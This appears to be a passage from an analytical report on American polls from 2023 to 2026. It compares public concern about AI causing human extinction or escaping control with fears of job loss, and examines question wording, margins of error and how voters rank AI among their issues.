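| Politico, September 13 to 15 | The risk of advanced AI destroying humanity | 17% almost certain | 63% saw at least a moderate risk |
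| Quinnipiac, published September 30 | Future AI systems potentially threatening human survival | 38% very concerned | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

YouGov and Quinnipiac both asked people about their concern, but their totals differ by 28 points. YouGov asked about the possibility that AI *will* end the human race, while Quinnipiac asked about AI that *could potentially threaten* human survival. Quinnipiac's wording is weaker, since humanity can survive a threat. Someone who expects AI to create dangers that governments will eventually contain might be concerned about a threat to human survival but not about the end of the human race.

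Two polls from 2024 suggest how much this matters. In July, 64% to 65% of Noble's respondents agreed that careless use of AI could threaten "the survival of the human race". MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports that only 36% of adults were concerned about AI causing the end of the human race in a survey from late November to early December. That gap was also 28 or 29 points, almost two years before the September warnings. The comparison is rough, because Noble interviewed registered voters and asked whether they agreed with a statement. Still, it shows that a gap this large can arise without a major change in the news.

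The option to answer "not sure" explains some of the difference. YouGov offered it on its extinction question, and 18% of respondents chose it in April 2026. In Quinnipiac's poll, the four levels of concern add up to 98%, leaving only 2% of respondents outside them. Without the undecided, the concerned share is 45/83, or 54%, in YouGov's poll and 73/98, or 74%, in Quinnipiac's, which reduces the gap from 28 points to 20. This calculation assumes that unsure respondents would have split like everyone else if YouGov had pressed them, but they might well have leaned towards "not very concerned".

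Politico came closer to asking about likelihood, but it asked people to describe the size of a risk. A risk is less than a certainty, so a person could call it moderate while expecting humanity to survive. Politico also set no deadline, asking whether AI could *eventually* destroy humanity. Deadlines can greatly change people's answers. In April 2023, YouGov found that 18% of adults thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end, from any cause, within ten years, and 51% thought so about the next thousand years.

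Earlier questions in a survey can also influence answers, but YouGov's polling suggests the effect is small here. Its first poll of April 2023 asked about extinction right after a question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics objected that this might frighten people, so in the second poll YouGov moved the "profound risks" question later and first asked about human extinction in general. The share concerned about AI ending humanity was 46% both times. YouGov also made several other changes, and two of the changes could have cancelled each other out, but question order seems unlikely to have had a large effect.

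### The same question since 2023

Comparing answers to the same question over time is the best way to see whether opinion has changed. The series began with YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), which YouGov repeated under the same title that November.

| Date | Sample | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 19% | 27% | 46% |
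| November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| November to December 2024 | 1,110 adults | not given | not given | 36% |
| March to April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 18% | 27% | 45% |

To judge whether the fall and recovery are real, we need a margin of error for the difference between two polls. For two random samples with shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ and sizes *n*₁ and *n*₂, it is:

1.96 × √[*D* × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)]

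Here *D* is the design effect of the weighting, commonly estimated as 1 plus the square of the weights' standard deviation when the average weight is 1. In the 2026 survey the standard deviation was 0.809, so *D* is about 1.65. This also explains why YouGov's published margin is ±3.8 points instead of the ±3.0 given by the formula for an unweighted sample.

If we use the same *D* for both polls, the margin of error on the change from 36% in late 2024 to 45% in 2026 is ±5.2 points, so the nine-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance. The seven-point fall from November 2023 to late 2024 also exceeds its margin of about ±4.6 points. Over the whole period, concern went from 46% to 45%, with a margin of about ±3.9 points on the change, so there is no sign of a lasting change. All these margins are calculated as if the opt-in samples were random, but errors from using volunteers may partly cancel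 out when the same firm recruits from the same panel each time.

Overall concern therefore dipped, but it had fully recovered five months before the September warnings. The share who were *very* concerned was 18% or 19% in each of the three polls that reported it. The "not sure" share rose from 13% in April 2023 to 18% in 2026.

Changes among political groups can offset each other and leave the national total stable. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, and the gap had grown from 3 points to 17. If liberals make up about three in ten adults and moderates' views did not change, the 19-point rise among liberals would add nearly six points to the national total.

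People who are more familiar with AI seem to be more worried about it. In April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In the 2024 survey, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% overall. Age could explain some of this, since young people were also more concerned and probably use AI more. Still, these figures give little reason to think that getting more people to try AI would reassure the public.

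### Extinction next to other fears

YouGov's survey of spring 2026 also asked about less drastic harms, and most of them worried more people than extinction did. AI replacing human jobs concerned 76% of adult citizens, compared with 45% for the end of the human race. Some 45% were very concerned about jobs, and 18% about extinction. Misleading fake video and audio concerned 81%, and a decline of human oversight in decision-making concerned 80%. The question about oversight is close to asking about losing control of AI, but it also covers uses such as a bank letting software refuse loans.

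AI didn't come near the top when YouGov (2025) asked adult citizens in August 2025 to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. Nuclear war led with 55%, followed by climate change with 34% and a pandemic with 26%.

In the 2026 survey, 75% wanted AI to be more regulated, and only 4% wanted it less regulated. Since 45% were concerned that AI would end the human race, at least 30% of adult citizens wanted more regulation without having that concern. The question didn't specify which level of government should act. When YouGov asked about the federal government blocking states from passing their own AI laws, 40% were opposed, 31% in favour and 30% unsure.

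### Whether the warnings changed opinion

Fear of AI seems to have grown mostly in the year or so before September 2026, and the warnings may have done more to make pollsters ask about extinction than to make people fear it. The clearest evidence comes from the Quinnipiac University Poll, although it asked about AI in general. *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that 55% of adults in March 2026 expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025. After the warnings, the figure was 53%. The share who told Quinnipiac that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI had also risen before the warnings, from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. Gallup likewise found that Americans' attitudes towards AI worsened in 2026 after two years of improvement, especially among young adults.

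In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on September 20, 69% said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. The poll also found that 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% a month earlier. This was a new high, as Reuters reported, but the three-point change is within the margin of error if the August sample was about as large. People could also become more afraid of future extinction without changing their minds about AI's effects today.

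Some evidence points the other way. YouGov described concerns as "rising quickly" in its poll of September 18 to 21, and concern among liberals has risen sharply. But YouGov measured that rise against 2023, so it could have happened at any time in the three years between. It might reflect the warnings, the growing closeness between technology companies and a Republican president, or the steady improvement of AI. If Democrats responded to Amodei while Republicans responded to Trump, the two effects could also partly cancel out, leaving little change in the national totals.

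It is easier to establish that the warnings prompted pollsters to ask about AI than to measure how much they changed public opinion. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* cited the week's warnings as its reason for looking at public opinion, and Quinnipiac's release opened with recent warnings about rogue AI agents. The Politico and Quinnipiac polls can't show the warnings' effect on their own, because both measured opinion after the warnings had begun. A pollster would need to have asked the same extinction question in August and again in late September, preferably of the same people.

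## The Reuters/Ipsos and AP-NORC polls of 2025 and 2026: job loss compared with loss of control

In an October 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of registered voters said AI was a threat to American workers, and 62% worried that it could escape control and endanger humanity's future. The poll asked about the two fears separately, so voters could say that AI threatens jobs without denying that it threatens humanity, which The Center Square's combined question did not allow. Jobs led by 22 points, compared with a much smaller lead when Ipsos asked adults about similar fears in August 2025. But when pollsters asked what the government should do about AI, safety and human control drew at least as much support as protecting workers or the economy.

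### What voters feared in October 2026

Ipsos interviewed the voters from September 30 to October 5, according to its *Latest U.S. opinion polls* (2026). AI came first among four possible threats to American workers. International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026) reported that 74% saw competition from foreign workers as a threat, 73% large corporations and 60% illegal immigration.

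The likely reason for AI's 24-point lead over illegal immigration is that immigration divides the parties and job losses from AI mostly don't. In a June poll of 4,531 adults (Ipsos, 2026), 82% of Republicans and 7% of Democrats approved of Trump's handling of immigration. In the same poll, 72% of Republicans and 84% of Democrats were concerned that AI would eliminate jobs in some professions.

The other threats on the list also suggest that respondents didn't need to be very alarmed to call something a threat. For example, 73% of voters called large corporations a threat to workers, even though corporations employ many of those workers. A voter could also call AI a threat because it might hold down wages, without expecting mass unemployment. A December 2025 survey of 1,000 registered voters, published by the Napolitan News Service (2025), did measure how strongly people felt, and found that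 36% were very concerned about AI taking American workers' jobs and 41% were somewhat concerned. If opinion was similar in October, fewer than half of the 84% were very worried.

The 62% figure comes from a Taiwanese account of the Reuters story, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026). The article paraphrases the poll question in Chinese, so the English wording may have been slightly stronger or weaker. The paraphrased question leaves out voters whose main fear is misuse by people and is milder than a question about extinction.

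Ipsos asked about the two fears separately, but at least 46% of voters must have reported both, since 84% saw a threat to workers and 62% worried about losing control of AI, which adds up to 146%. That means at least 74% of those worried about losing control also saw a threat to workers. At least 22% of all voters saw a threat to workers without worrying about losing control, and at most 16% worried only about losing control.

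### Which results are comparable over time

Ipsos has asked Americans about these fears since 2023, but the questions have changed from one poll to the next.

| Date | Population | What Ipsos asked about | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Adults | AI could threaten civilisation | 61% |
| August 2025 | Adults | AI putting too many people out of work permanently | 71% |
| August 2025 | Adults | AI having unpredictable consequences that people can't control | 67% |
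| June 2026 | Adults | AI eliminating jobs in some professions | 75% |
| June 2026 | Adults | AI putting the respondent or someone in their household out of work | 53% |
| October 2026 | Registered voters | AI as a threat to American workers | 84% |
| October 2026 | Registered voters | AI escaping control and endangering humanity's future | 62% |

The share of people who feared for other people's jobs could have risen from 71% to 75% to 84% without anyone changing their mind, because each question was easier to agree with than the one before. The August 2025 question was about too many people losing work permanently. The June 2026 question was about the loss of some jobs in some professions, which almost any new technology causes. By October, Ipsos was asking about a threat to workers in general.

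The two figures for humanity aren't a trend either. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* overstated the May 2023 result, since respondents had only said that AI *could* threaten civilisation. In October 2026, Ipsos asked registered voters about a specific route to disaster, loss of control. The one-point difference between the results fits YouGov's finding that concern about extinction was about the same in spring 2026 as in 2023, but it is weak evidence by itself.

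One question from the June 2026 poll can be compared with an earlier result. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reported that 73% were worried about the increased use of AI, up from 68% in 2023. Ipsos's question codes support the comparison, since they appear to end in the year when Ipsos first used each question. This question's code ends in "Y23", while those for the two job questions end in "Y26". The five-point rise is modest, considering how far AI spread in those three years.

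Opinion on military use of AI changed more. In August 2025, 48% of adults said the government should never use AI to choose the target of a military strike, according to Lange and Alper of Reuters. By October 2026, 57% of registered voters opposed this use. 商傳媒 gives the earlier figure as 49%, probably because Reuters recalculated it for registered voters only. If so, adults and registered voters had nearly identical views on this question, and the switch from adults to registered voters matters less than the changes in wording elsewhere in the table.

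Gallup is a better source for the trend in fears about jobs because it has repeatedly asked what AI will do to the number of jobs in the United States over the next ten years. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 79% of adults expected AI to reduce the number, up from 73% a year earlier and 75% before that. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 62% to 75% in one year. Because the question is about likelihood, the results show that people expect job losses as well as worrying about them.

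In June 2026, 75% of respondents were concerned about jobs in some professions (41% very concerned), but only 53% were concerned about a job in their own household (27% very concerned). Reuters reported that concern about one's own household was fairly similar across ages, sexes and levels of education. Ipsos' table shows that 22% were not very concerned about their own household and 15% were not at all concerned, though Reuters wrote that 37% didn't worry about this "at all".

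### Safety and the economy as reasons to regulate

The August 2025 poll is the most useful of the Reuters/Ipsos polls for connecting fear with policy because it asked about both fears and about two reasons for regulation. Ipsos interviewed 4,446 adults from KnowledgePanel, its random-sample panel. According to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025), 68% said the government should regulate AI to ensure public safety, and 61% said it should do so to ensure economic stability. Majorities in both parties agreed.

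Permanent job loss concerned 71% of adults, while 67% said AI would have consequences that people couldn't control. The formula for the gap in The Center Square's poll also works for this four-point gap, with the variance multiplied by Ipsos' design effect of 1.11. Its two shares are now the people who feared only job loss and those who feared only uncontrollable consequences. The published results don't give these shares, but they must differ by 4 points and add up to at most 62, because 29% of adults didn't report the first fear and 33% didn't report the second. The 95% margin is therefore at most about ±2.4 points. The same method gives at most ±2.6 points for the seven-point gap between the two reasons for regulation. Neither gap is likely to be due to chance, so job loss was slightly the more common fear, but public safety was the more popular reason to regulate.

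One explanation is that many people who fear for jobs don't see regulation as the remedy. At least 10% of adults were concerned about permanent job loss but didn't support regulating AI for economic stability. They might prefer retraining or income support, like the 13% of Noble's respondents who wanted help for displaced workers but no regulation. People are also used to government safety rules for aircraft and medicines, and some may be warier when the government tries to manage the economy.

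The results suggest that safety is a more popular reason than the economy for regulating AI, but not that fear of extinction is a more popular reason than fear of unemployment. Ipsos asked about "economic stability," which could bring to mind inflation or a stock market crash as well as jobs. The other reason, "public safety," is even further from the survival of humanity, since it also covers self-driving cars, scams and chatbots that give dangerous medical advice. Ipsos also asked everyone about both reasons, so the poll wasn't an experiment on which one persuades more people.

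The fear of uncontrollable consequences also covers much more than a threat to humanity. Someone who thinks social media changed childhood in ways nobody could control might expect the same from AI. This may be why job loss led by only four points in August 2025 but by 22 in October 2026, when the question mentioned humanity's future.

Job loss wasn't the most common fear in August 2025 either. Lange and Alper reported that 77% worried about people using AI to stir up political chaos, and about two thirds worried that people would give up human relationships for AI companions. About as many people worried about AI companions as about consequences beyond human control, though few would rank the two dangers equally.

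### Human control as a task for government

The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) asked about government priorities rather than fears. It interviewed 2,140 adults from a random-sample panel between September 24 and 28, 2026. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting American workers.

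Because both answers are rounded to "about eight in ten," either job loss or loss of control could be slightly ahead. The poll's margin of error of ±2.9 points implies a design effect of about 1.9, so chance alone could produce a gap of up to nearly four points between them. A 22-point lead for job loss, like the one in the Reuters/Ipsos poll a week later, would still show after rounding.

Human control and protecting workers scored high, but only about half of respondents gave the same importance rating to promoting technological innovation, and slightly fewer gave it to competing with China, Ortutay and Sanders reported. The high scores therefore reflect some judgement about what matters, rather than a tendency to call every worthy goal important.

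Respondents probably give more weight to human control as a government task than to loss of control as a fear because people can want a precaution against something they don't expect. A passenger who is sure the plane won't crash still wants someone to inspect it. The phrase "human control" also appeals to people who have never thought about extinction but want a doctor, not a program, to make the final decision about their treatment.

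AP-NORC also found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said "too fast", whereas similar shares of both parties rated human control and protecting workers as highly important. Republicans may be more willing to support these goals than a slowdown, which Trump opposed and which could help China.

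Answers to the question about speed don't show which harm people had in mind. Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher who took part, wanted regulation mainly to protect children, teenagers and privacy. Her main reasons were neither job loss nor extinction, and the same may be true of many other people.

### Support for stricter rules by party

In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter regulation of AI. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) quotes Reuters as saying that most voters wanted the government to "write new regulations", so the result seems to concern binding rules rather than voluntary commitments. Trump had just announced that several AI companies had agreed to follow safety principles voluntarily. In the poll, 57% of voters thought his administration wasn't taking the risks seriously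 enough or at all.

The Republican figure is a little higher than the 54% of Republicans who told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. The polls sampled different populations, which may explain the difference, but a person can also want stricter rules for AI without wanting it to develop more slowly. Kelly Opp, a New Mexico Republican whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, worried that people would overuse AI and lose personal connections, but said its speed "doesn't really bother me".

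Republicans were less keen on limiting the construction of data centres. In the October poll, 56% of voters supported limits, including 69% of Democrats, 55% of independents and 43% of Republicans. The 26-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is wider than the 19-point gap on regulation in general. Some Republicans who want stricter rules for AI evidently don't support limits on building the facilities that run it.

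The Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on September 20 gives better evidence on who people want to make the rules. Lange (2026), in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, reported that most of the 1,277 adults wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards. Seventy-three percent of respondents thought AI companies hadn't gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. Distrust of the companies may therefore be one reason people want the government involved, whichever harm they fear most.

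In the September poll, 55% said slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% said it would be a bad thing, with the rest unsure or not answering. Asked which was more important for the United States, 73% chose developing AI safely and responsibly, and 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world. The second result is closer to Quinnipiac's 81% to 14% than to Politico's 43% to 37%, probably because Ipsos, like Quinnipiac, didn't ask people to accept losing the lead.

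These findings don't show that AI decides many votes. In late August, 47% of registered voters told Ipsos that the cost of living would be the most important factor in their midterm vote. After the October poll, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that AI was an important consideration but was not, and should not be, most Americans' top issue, 商傳媒 reported.

### Why jobs lead in separate questions but not in a forced choice

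In The Center Square's April 2025 poll, 33% chose the threat answer and 31% the jobs answer. This near tie appears to contradict the polls that asked about each fear separately.

| Poll | Jobs or the economy | Control, safety or humanity |
|---|---|---|
| *Fears, asked about separately* | | |
| Reuters/Ipsos, August 2025 | 71% | 67% |
| YouGov, March to April 2026 | 76% | 45% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026 | 84% | 62% |
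| *What the government should do, asked about separately* | | |
| Reuters/Ipsos, August 2025 | 61% | 68% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | About 80% | About 80% |
| *One answer only, fear and policy combined* | | |
| The Center Square, April 2025 | 31% | 33% |

When pollsters ask about each risk separately, they count everyone who is at least somewhat worried, and many people worry about job loss because they expect it to happen. Gallup found that 79% of adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, while in The Argument's June 2026 poll only about a quarter of registered voters thought extinction was likely. How far concern about job loss exceeds concern about the danger to humanity still depends on how pollsters describe that danger. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 73% were concerned about AI that could potentially threaten human survival, nearly as many as the 75% who told Ipsos in June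 that they were concerned about jobs in some professions.

When a poll asks people to choose the greater of two fears, each person counts once, so the result depends mainly on what people with both fears choose. Suppose Ipsos had asked the voters it polled in October which fear was greater, and everyone with only one fear had chosen that one. The table shows how many voters with both fears would have had to choose the threat to humanity for the two fears to tie.

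| | If as many as possible have both fears | If as few as possible have both fears |
|---|---|---|
| Both fears | 62% | 46% |
| Jobs only | 22% | 38% |
| Humanity only | 0% | 16% |
| Neither | 16% | 0% |
| Share of those with both who must choose humanity for a tie | 68% | 74% |

A 22-point lead for job loss would become a tie if about seven in ten of the people with both fears ranked the threat to humanity first. That is plausible, since extinction would be far worse than unemployment, but some would certainly choose jobs. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing jobs to AI, including his own. He pictured self-driving trucks on the interstate day and night. He also mentioned *The Terminator*, in which robots set out to kill everyone, and said he didn't know where AI would end up.

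People like Theusch couldn't choose jobs in answer to The Center Square's question without also saying that AI is no threat to humanity. If voters had answered in line with the fears they reported in October 2026, the threat answer would have won easily, with up to 62% against 22% to 38% for jobs. It got 33%, perhaps partly because it said that AI *poses* a threat, while Ipsos asked whether AI *could* endanger humanity. The near tie therefore seems to have come from strong wording that reduced support for the threat answer and a denial of any threat that reduced support for the jobs answer.

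The Center Square's results are compatible with the high levels of concern about job loss in other polls. The 31% who chose the jobs answer expected heavy job losses, and the 13% who wanted help for displaced workers presumably expected some. If everyone who chose the threat answer also expected job losses, the total would be 77%, about the same as the 76% who told YouGov a year later that they were concerned about AI replacing human jobs.

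## The Argument's poll of June 2026: voters who expect extinction but rank other issues higher

In June 2026, 27% of registered voters told The Argument, an American online magazine that runs its own polls, that AI was likely to make humanity extinct. Only 6% put AI among their two top issues, and 25% expected extinction but left AI out of their top two. The magazine wrote in its headline that these voters "don't care", which is an overstatement, because an issue can matter a great deal to someone and still come third. But it is odd to expect extinction and rank two other issues above AI. The best-supported explanations are that extinction seems distant and the cost of living more immediate. Some of the 27% also probably don't hold the belief very firmly.

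### How The Argument ran the poll

The magazine surveyed 3,008 registered voters from May 29 to June 3. According to The Argument's *How our surveys work*, the firm Verasight recruits respondents through text messages, online targeting and randomly chosen home addresses, so the sample combines random and opt-in recruitment. Verasight confirms that each person is registered to vote and discards anyone who finishes in under 30% of the median time. The magazine then weights the answers to match all registered voters, including by how they voted in 2024. Its first survey had a design effect of 1.2. If this survey's was similar, the margin of error is about ±1.7 points on the 27% and ±0.9 points on the 6%.

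Jain (2026), the magazine's director of political data, complained in *Four things I changed my mind on after a year of polling* that interest groups dominate issue polling, often write biased questions and sometimes withhold results they dislike. The Argument asks experts from across the political spectrum to review its wording, and it publishes everything it asks. These practices make slanted questions less likely, but respondents can still mean different things by "likely". Jain's summary of the extinction result also mentions no deadline, so the 27% could include people thinking of the next decade and people thinking of the next few centuries.

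Jain writes that "large swaths" of voters think AI could cause mass unemployment, but he gives no percentage and reports no result on federal regulation. Only paying subscribers can see the magazine's full crosstabs. The Center Square's *70% of Americans 'concerned' AI will take jobs* (2026) reported a poll from the same week, but the question was about concern, so the poll doesn't show how many voters expected mass unemployment.

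The policy results that The Argument published are about work. Its *Americans want artisanal code* reports that 44% of voters supported banning AI from replacing people in software engineering, while 41% opposed a ban. Voters split evenly on a ban for manufacturing, at 44% each, and opposed bans in many other professions by double-digit margins. They also said they would support a jobs guarantee or a universal basic income if AI caused widespread problems. These results don't show whether voters who expected extinction supported federal regulation more than other voters did.

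### Belief hardly predicts priority

The three published percentages are enough to fill in a table of belief against priority, per 100 voters.

| | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think extinction likely | 2 | 25 | 27 |
| Everyone else | 4 | 69 | 73 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

Of every 100 voters, 27 thought extinction likely, and 2 of them (7%) put AI in their top two issues, compared with 4 of the other 73 (5%). If the belief and the priority were unrelated, we would expect 27% of the 6% who put AI in their top two, or 1.6 voters in every 100, to combine them, which is close to the actual figure of about 2.

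Rounding matters a lot here because the difference is only 2 percentage points. A published 27% can be anything from 26.5% to 27.5%, and a published 25% anything from 24.5% to 25.5%, so the difference could be anywhere from 1 to 3 points. The 6% could be anything from 5.5% to 6.5%.

| Share putting AI in their top two | Rounding that most weakens the link | Published figures | Rounding that most strengthens the link |
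|---|---|---|---|
| Among those who think extinction likely | 3.8% | 7.4% | 10.9% |
| Among everyone else | 7.5% | 5.5% | 3.4% |

People who expect extinction could therefore be anywhere from half to three times as likely as other voters to prioritise AI. Jain wrote that "exactly one-quarter" of voters expected extinction but gave AI low priority. If he meant 25.0%, the range for those who expect extinction narrows to between 5.7% and 9.1%. Even before accounting for rounding, the two-point difference between the groups has a sampling margin of about ±2.2 points, with a design effect of 1.2.

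So we can't tell from the poll whether expecting extinction makes a voter more likely to prioritise AI. But even with the most favourable rounding, 89% of voters who expect extinction left AI out of their top two issues, so the belief is far from enough to make AI a priority. Between 45% and 85% of the voters who did put AI in their top two don't think extinction is likely, so many of them must care about AI for other reasons, such as jobs, children or electricity bills.

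### Why extinction doesn't come first

Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think that the danger stays theoretical for voters who don't see it in their own lives. An older survey supports this. Rethink Priorities (2023) polled 2,444 American adults in April 2023 and estimated that 9% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50. If The Argument's respondents were similar, most of those who expect extinction don't expect it within ten years, and they might reasonably think about rent first when choosing a representative for a two-year term.

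But distance can't be the whole explanation, because AI also ranks low among people who think it could hurt them soon. In the June 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans worried about AI taking jobs in their own household, Reuters reported. If personal danger were enough to make AI a priority, far more than 6% of voters should have put it in their top two issues. Some voters who fear losing work to AI may have chosen "jobs" or "the economy" instead, since lists of issues usually include them. Voters who mainly fear extinction have no such alternative, so the 6% probably includes most of them.

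Competition from other issues explains more. In late August, 47% of registered voters told Ipsos that the cost of living would matter most to their midterm vote. Many people were already worried about money early in 2026. In a survey from that time by Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic polling firm, only 51% of respondents said they could usually buy the groceries they needed without worrying too much about the cost, and only 25% were confident about their financial future. The war with Iran was another competing issue. On election day, about six in ten voters thought the use of force had been wrong, according to Outlook India's *US Midterms 2026* (2026).

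Few issues can score highly when voters may choose only two. A June survey for Puck, a news company, also asked voters for the country's biggest and second-biggest issues, from a list of 16 (*June 2026 Omnibus Topline*, 2026). If every voter picks two of 16 issues, the average issue gets 12.5%, so 6% would be about half the average in a list of that length. Concern about AI looks more widespread when voters are asked about it separately. In *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, Harbath reports that 81% of voters called it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. A voter could give that answer and still consider many other issues more important than AI.

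Powerlessness is a weaker explanation, although many voters feel ignored. In The Argument's October poll of 1,549 registered voters, 24% said Democratic leaders listen to "people like me" and 17% said so of Republican leaders (Demsas, 2026, *The 4 biggest surprises from our new poll of American voters*). Axios' *Youth poll* (2026) found suspicion and fatalism about AI among 18- to 34-year-olds. But people feel let down on other issues too. When Axios asked the same young people which party they trusted more to bring down the cost of living, the most common answer was neither, at 36%. If distrust of politicians were enough to make voters rank an issue lower, they should have ranked the cost of living lower too.

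Voters who want AI restrained may not know whom to vote for, which is a narrower and more convincing version of this explanation. In September, the New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small edge on handling AI (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). When neither party has a clear advantage on an issue, someone who cares about it has less reason to name it in a poll about an election. Voters also don't seem resigned. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that they want more influence over it.

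### How much of the 27% is firm belief

The remaining explanations concern the 27% figure itself. Some respondents may have hardly thought about their answer, or agreed with the idea only because it was in the question. If so, it is less surprising that they rank other issues higher, since people are unlikely to change their priorities because of an opinion they have just formed.

After 85% of voters took a side on the question about software engineers, a reader of The Argument found it incredible that so many people had a real view on such a niche topic. Jerusalem Demsas, the magazine's editor-in-chief, had a similar worry about universal basic income, because people who say they support it could be imagining $15,000 a year or $50,000. She described public opinion on AI as still forming.

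YouGov has found a sharp rise since 2023 in liberals' concern about AI ending humanity. Many of them may have held their earlier view loosely and taken cues from politics, but they may also have learned something about AI in three years. The best test is to ask the same people twice. The Annenberg Public Policy Center did this with other AI questions, interviewing 1,241 people in early 2026 and again that summer. However, its published totals don't show how many people changed their answers, because switches in opposite directions cancel out.

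There is better evidence that poll questions create some of the fear they measure. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, more people were concerned about extinction by AI than about extinction in general. YouGov called this an example of the *conjunction fallacy*, in which people judge a specific event more probable than a general one that includes it, though the poll asked about concern rather than probability, so the answers need not be a logical error. In the 2023 Rethink Priorities survey, only 4% chose AI as the *most* likely cause of extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war. Many of those who called extinction from AI fairly likely must have thought another cause even more likely.

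However, The Argument's respondents rejected most of the bans on AI in the workplace, some by wide margins, which suggests they weren't simply agreeing with whatever the magazine proposed. Suppose, though, that ten of The Argument's 27 points came from people like the one in ten who told YouGov in 2023 that every danger on its list concerned them, and that none of them put AI in their top two. Then 2 of the remaining 17 points, or 12%, would be people who prioritise AI, so the gap between belief and priority would remain.

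### Roe v. Wade or gun control

Jain believes that opinion on AI is dormant and could move quickly once the danger becomes real. He compares it to opinion on abortion. Polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court decision that protected abortion rights, was unpopular, but how badly this would hurt Republicans in 2022 became clear only after the court overturned it. Yank-Jacobs worries that voters won't care about AI until it causes a crisis. In a June poll, 74% of likely voters thought AI would become a more important political issue, according to the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026).

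Brad Carson, a former congressman who wants stronger AI safeguards, says voters may not mention AI spontaneously but find it very salient once someone connects it to prices or jobs (TechYes, 2026). Carson has an interest in saying so. His remarks also suggest only that prompting voters brings out a fear of unemployment, which doesn't mean it would bring out a fear of extinction.

The analogy with *Roe* is also imperfect because Americans had argued about abortion for half a century and knew where each party stood, whereas few had heard of AI extinction before 2023. Abortion bans also gave voters something to punish at the next election. Extinction would leave no voters, so the belief that AI will cause it could only start to influence votes after something smaller, such as an AI system escaping control and causing a disaster that people survive.

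Gun control is the less encouraging comparison. The Argument noted when it launched its polling that gun control does well in surveys, but ballot referendums suggest that it has no mass constituency. People can support a policy for decades, through many crises, without acting on that support. The 27% of voters who expect extinction probably include some who would act on their belief after a frightening event and others who agreed that extinction was likely but soon forgot about it. The poll can't show how many there are of each, so the 27% figure doesn't measure the size of a movement.

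### Pressure on Congress, and whether AI has risen since June

A member of Congress who ignores these voters risks little for now. If a House race with 300,000 voters matched the national figures, about 18,000 would put AI in their top two issues, and roughly 6,000 of those would think extinction likely. They can decide a close race, but only if the candidates disagree about AI and the voters know it. Many of the other 12,000 may want something different, such as protection for their jobs.

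When voters give an issue low priority, politicians can more easily go against majority opinion. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) describes a December 2025 poll in which support for more AI regulation exceeded opposition by 48 points. Trump still issued an order challenging state AI laws, which was a priority for the industry. But Congress had earlier defeated a moratorium on state regulation almost unanimously, so lawmakers sometimes side with the public even on an issue that few people vote on. Low priority can also make it easier for lawmakers to regulate AI, because few voters would punish them for it.

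AI was climbing the list of issues before June. The pollster Blue Rose ranked it 29th of 39 in early 2026, but its importance had grown more than any other issue's over the previous year. It already ranked above guns, climate change and abortion, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*. ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, accused Blue Rose in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) of using leading questions to test Democratic messages. That is a good reason to distrust Blue Rose's findings on which messages work, but it matters less for a ranking in which AI ranked low.

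It is unclear whether AI's rank has kept rising since then. The Argument polled again from October 21 to 23, after the September warnings, but Demsas's summary gives no new figure for it. Other autumn findings are about opinions rather than priorities. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026), for example, reported that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. The June poll is a good reason to doubt the headline's inference that this opposition could affect votes, since even among voters who expected extinction, most cared more about two other issues.

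## The AI Policy Institute's polls: which rules voters choose when there are alternatives

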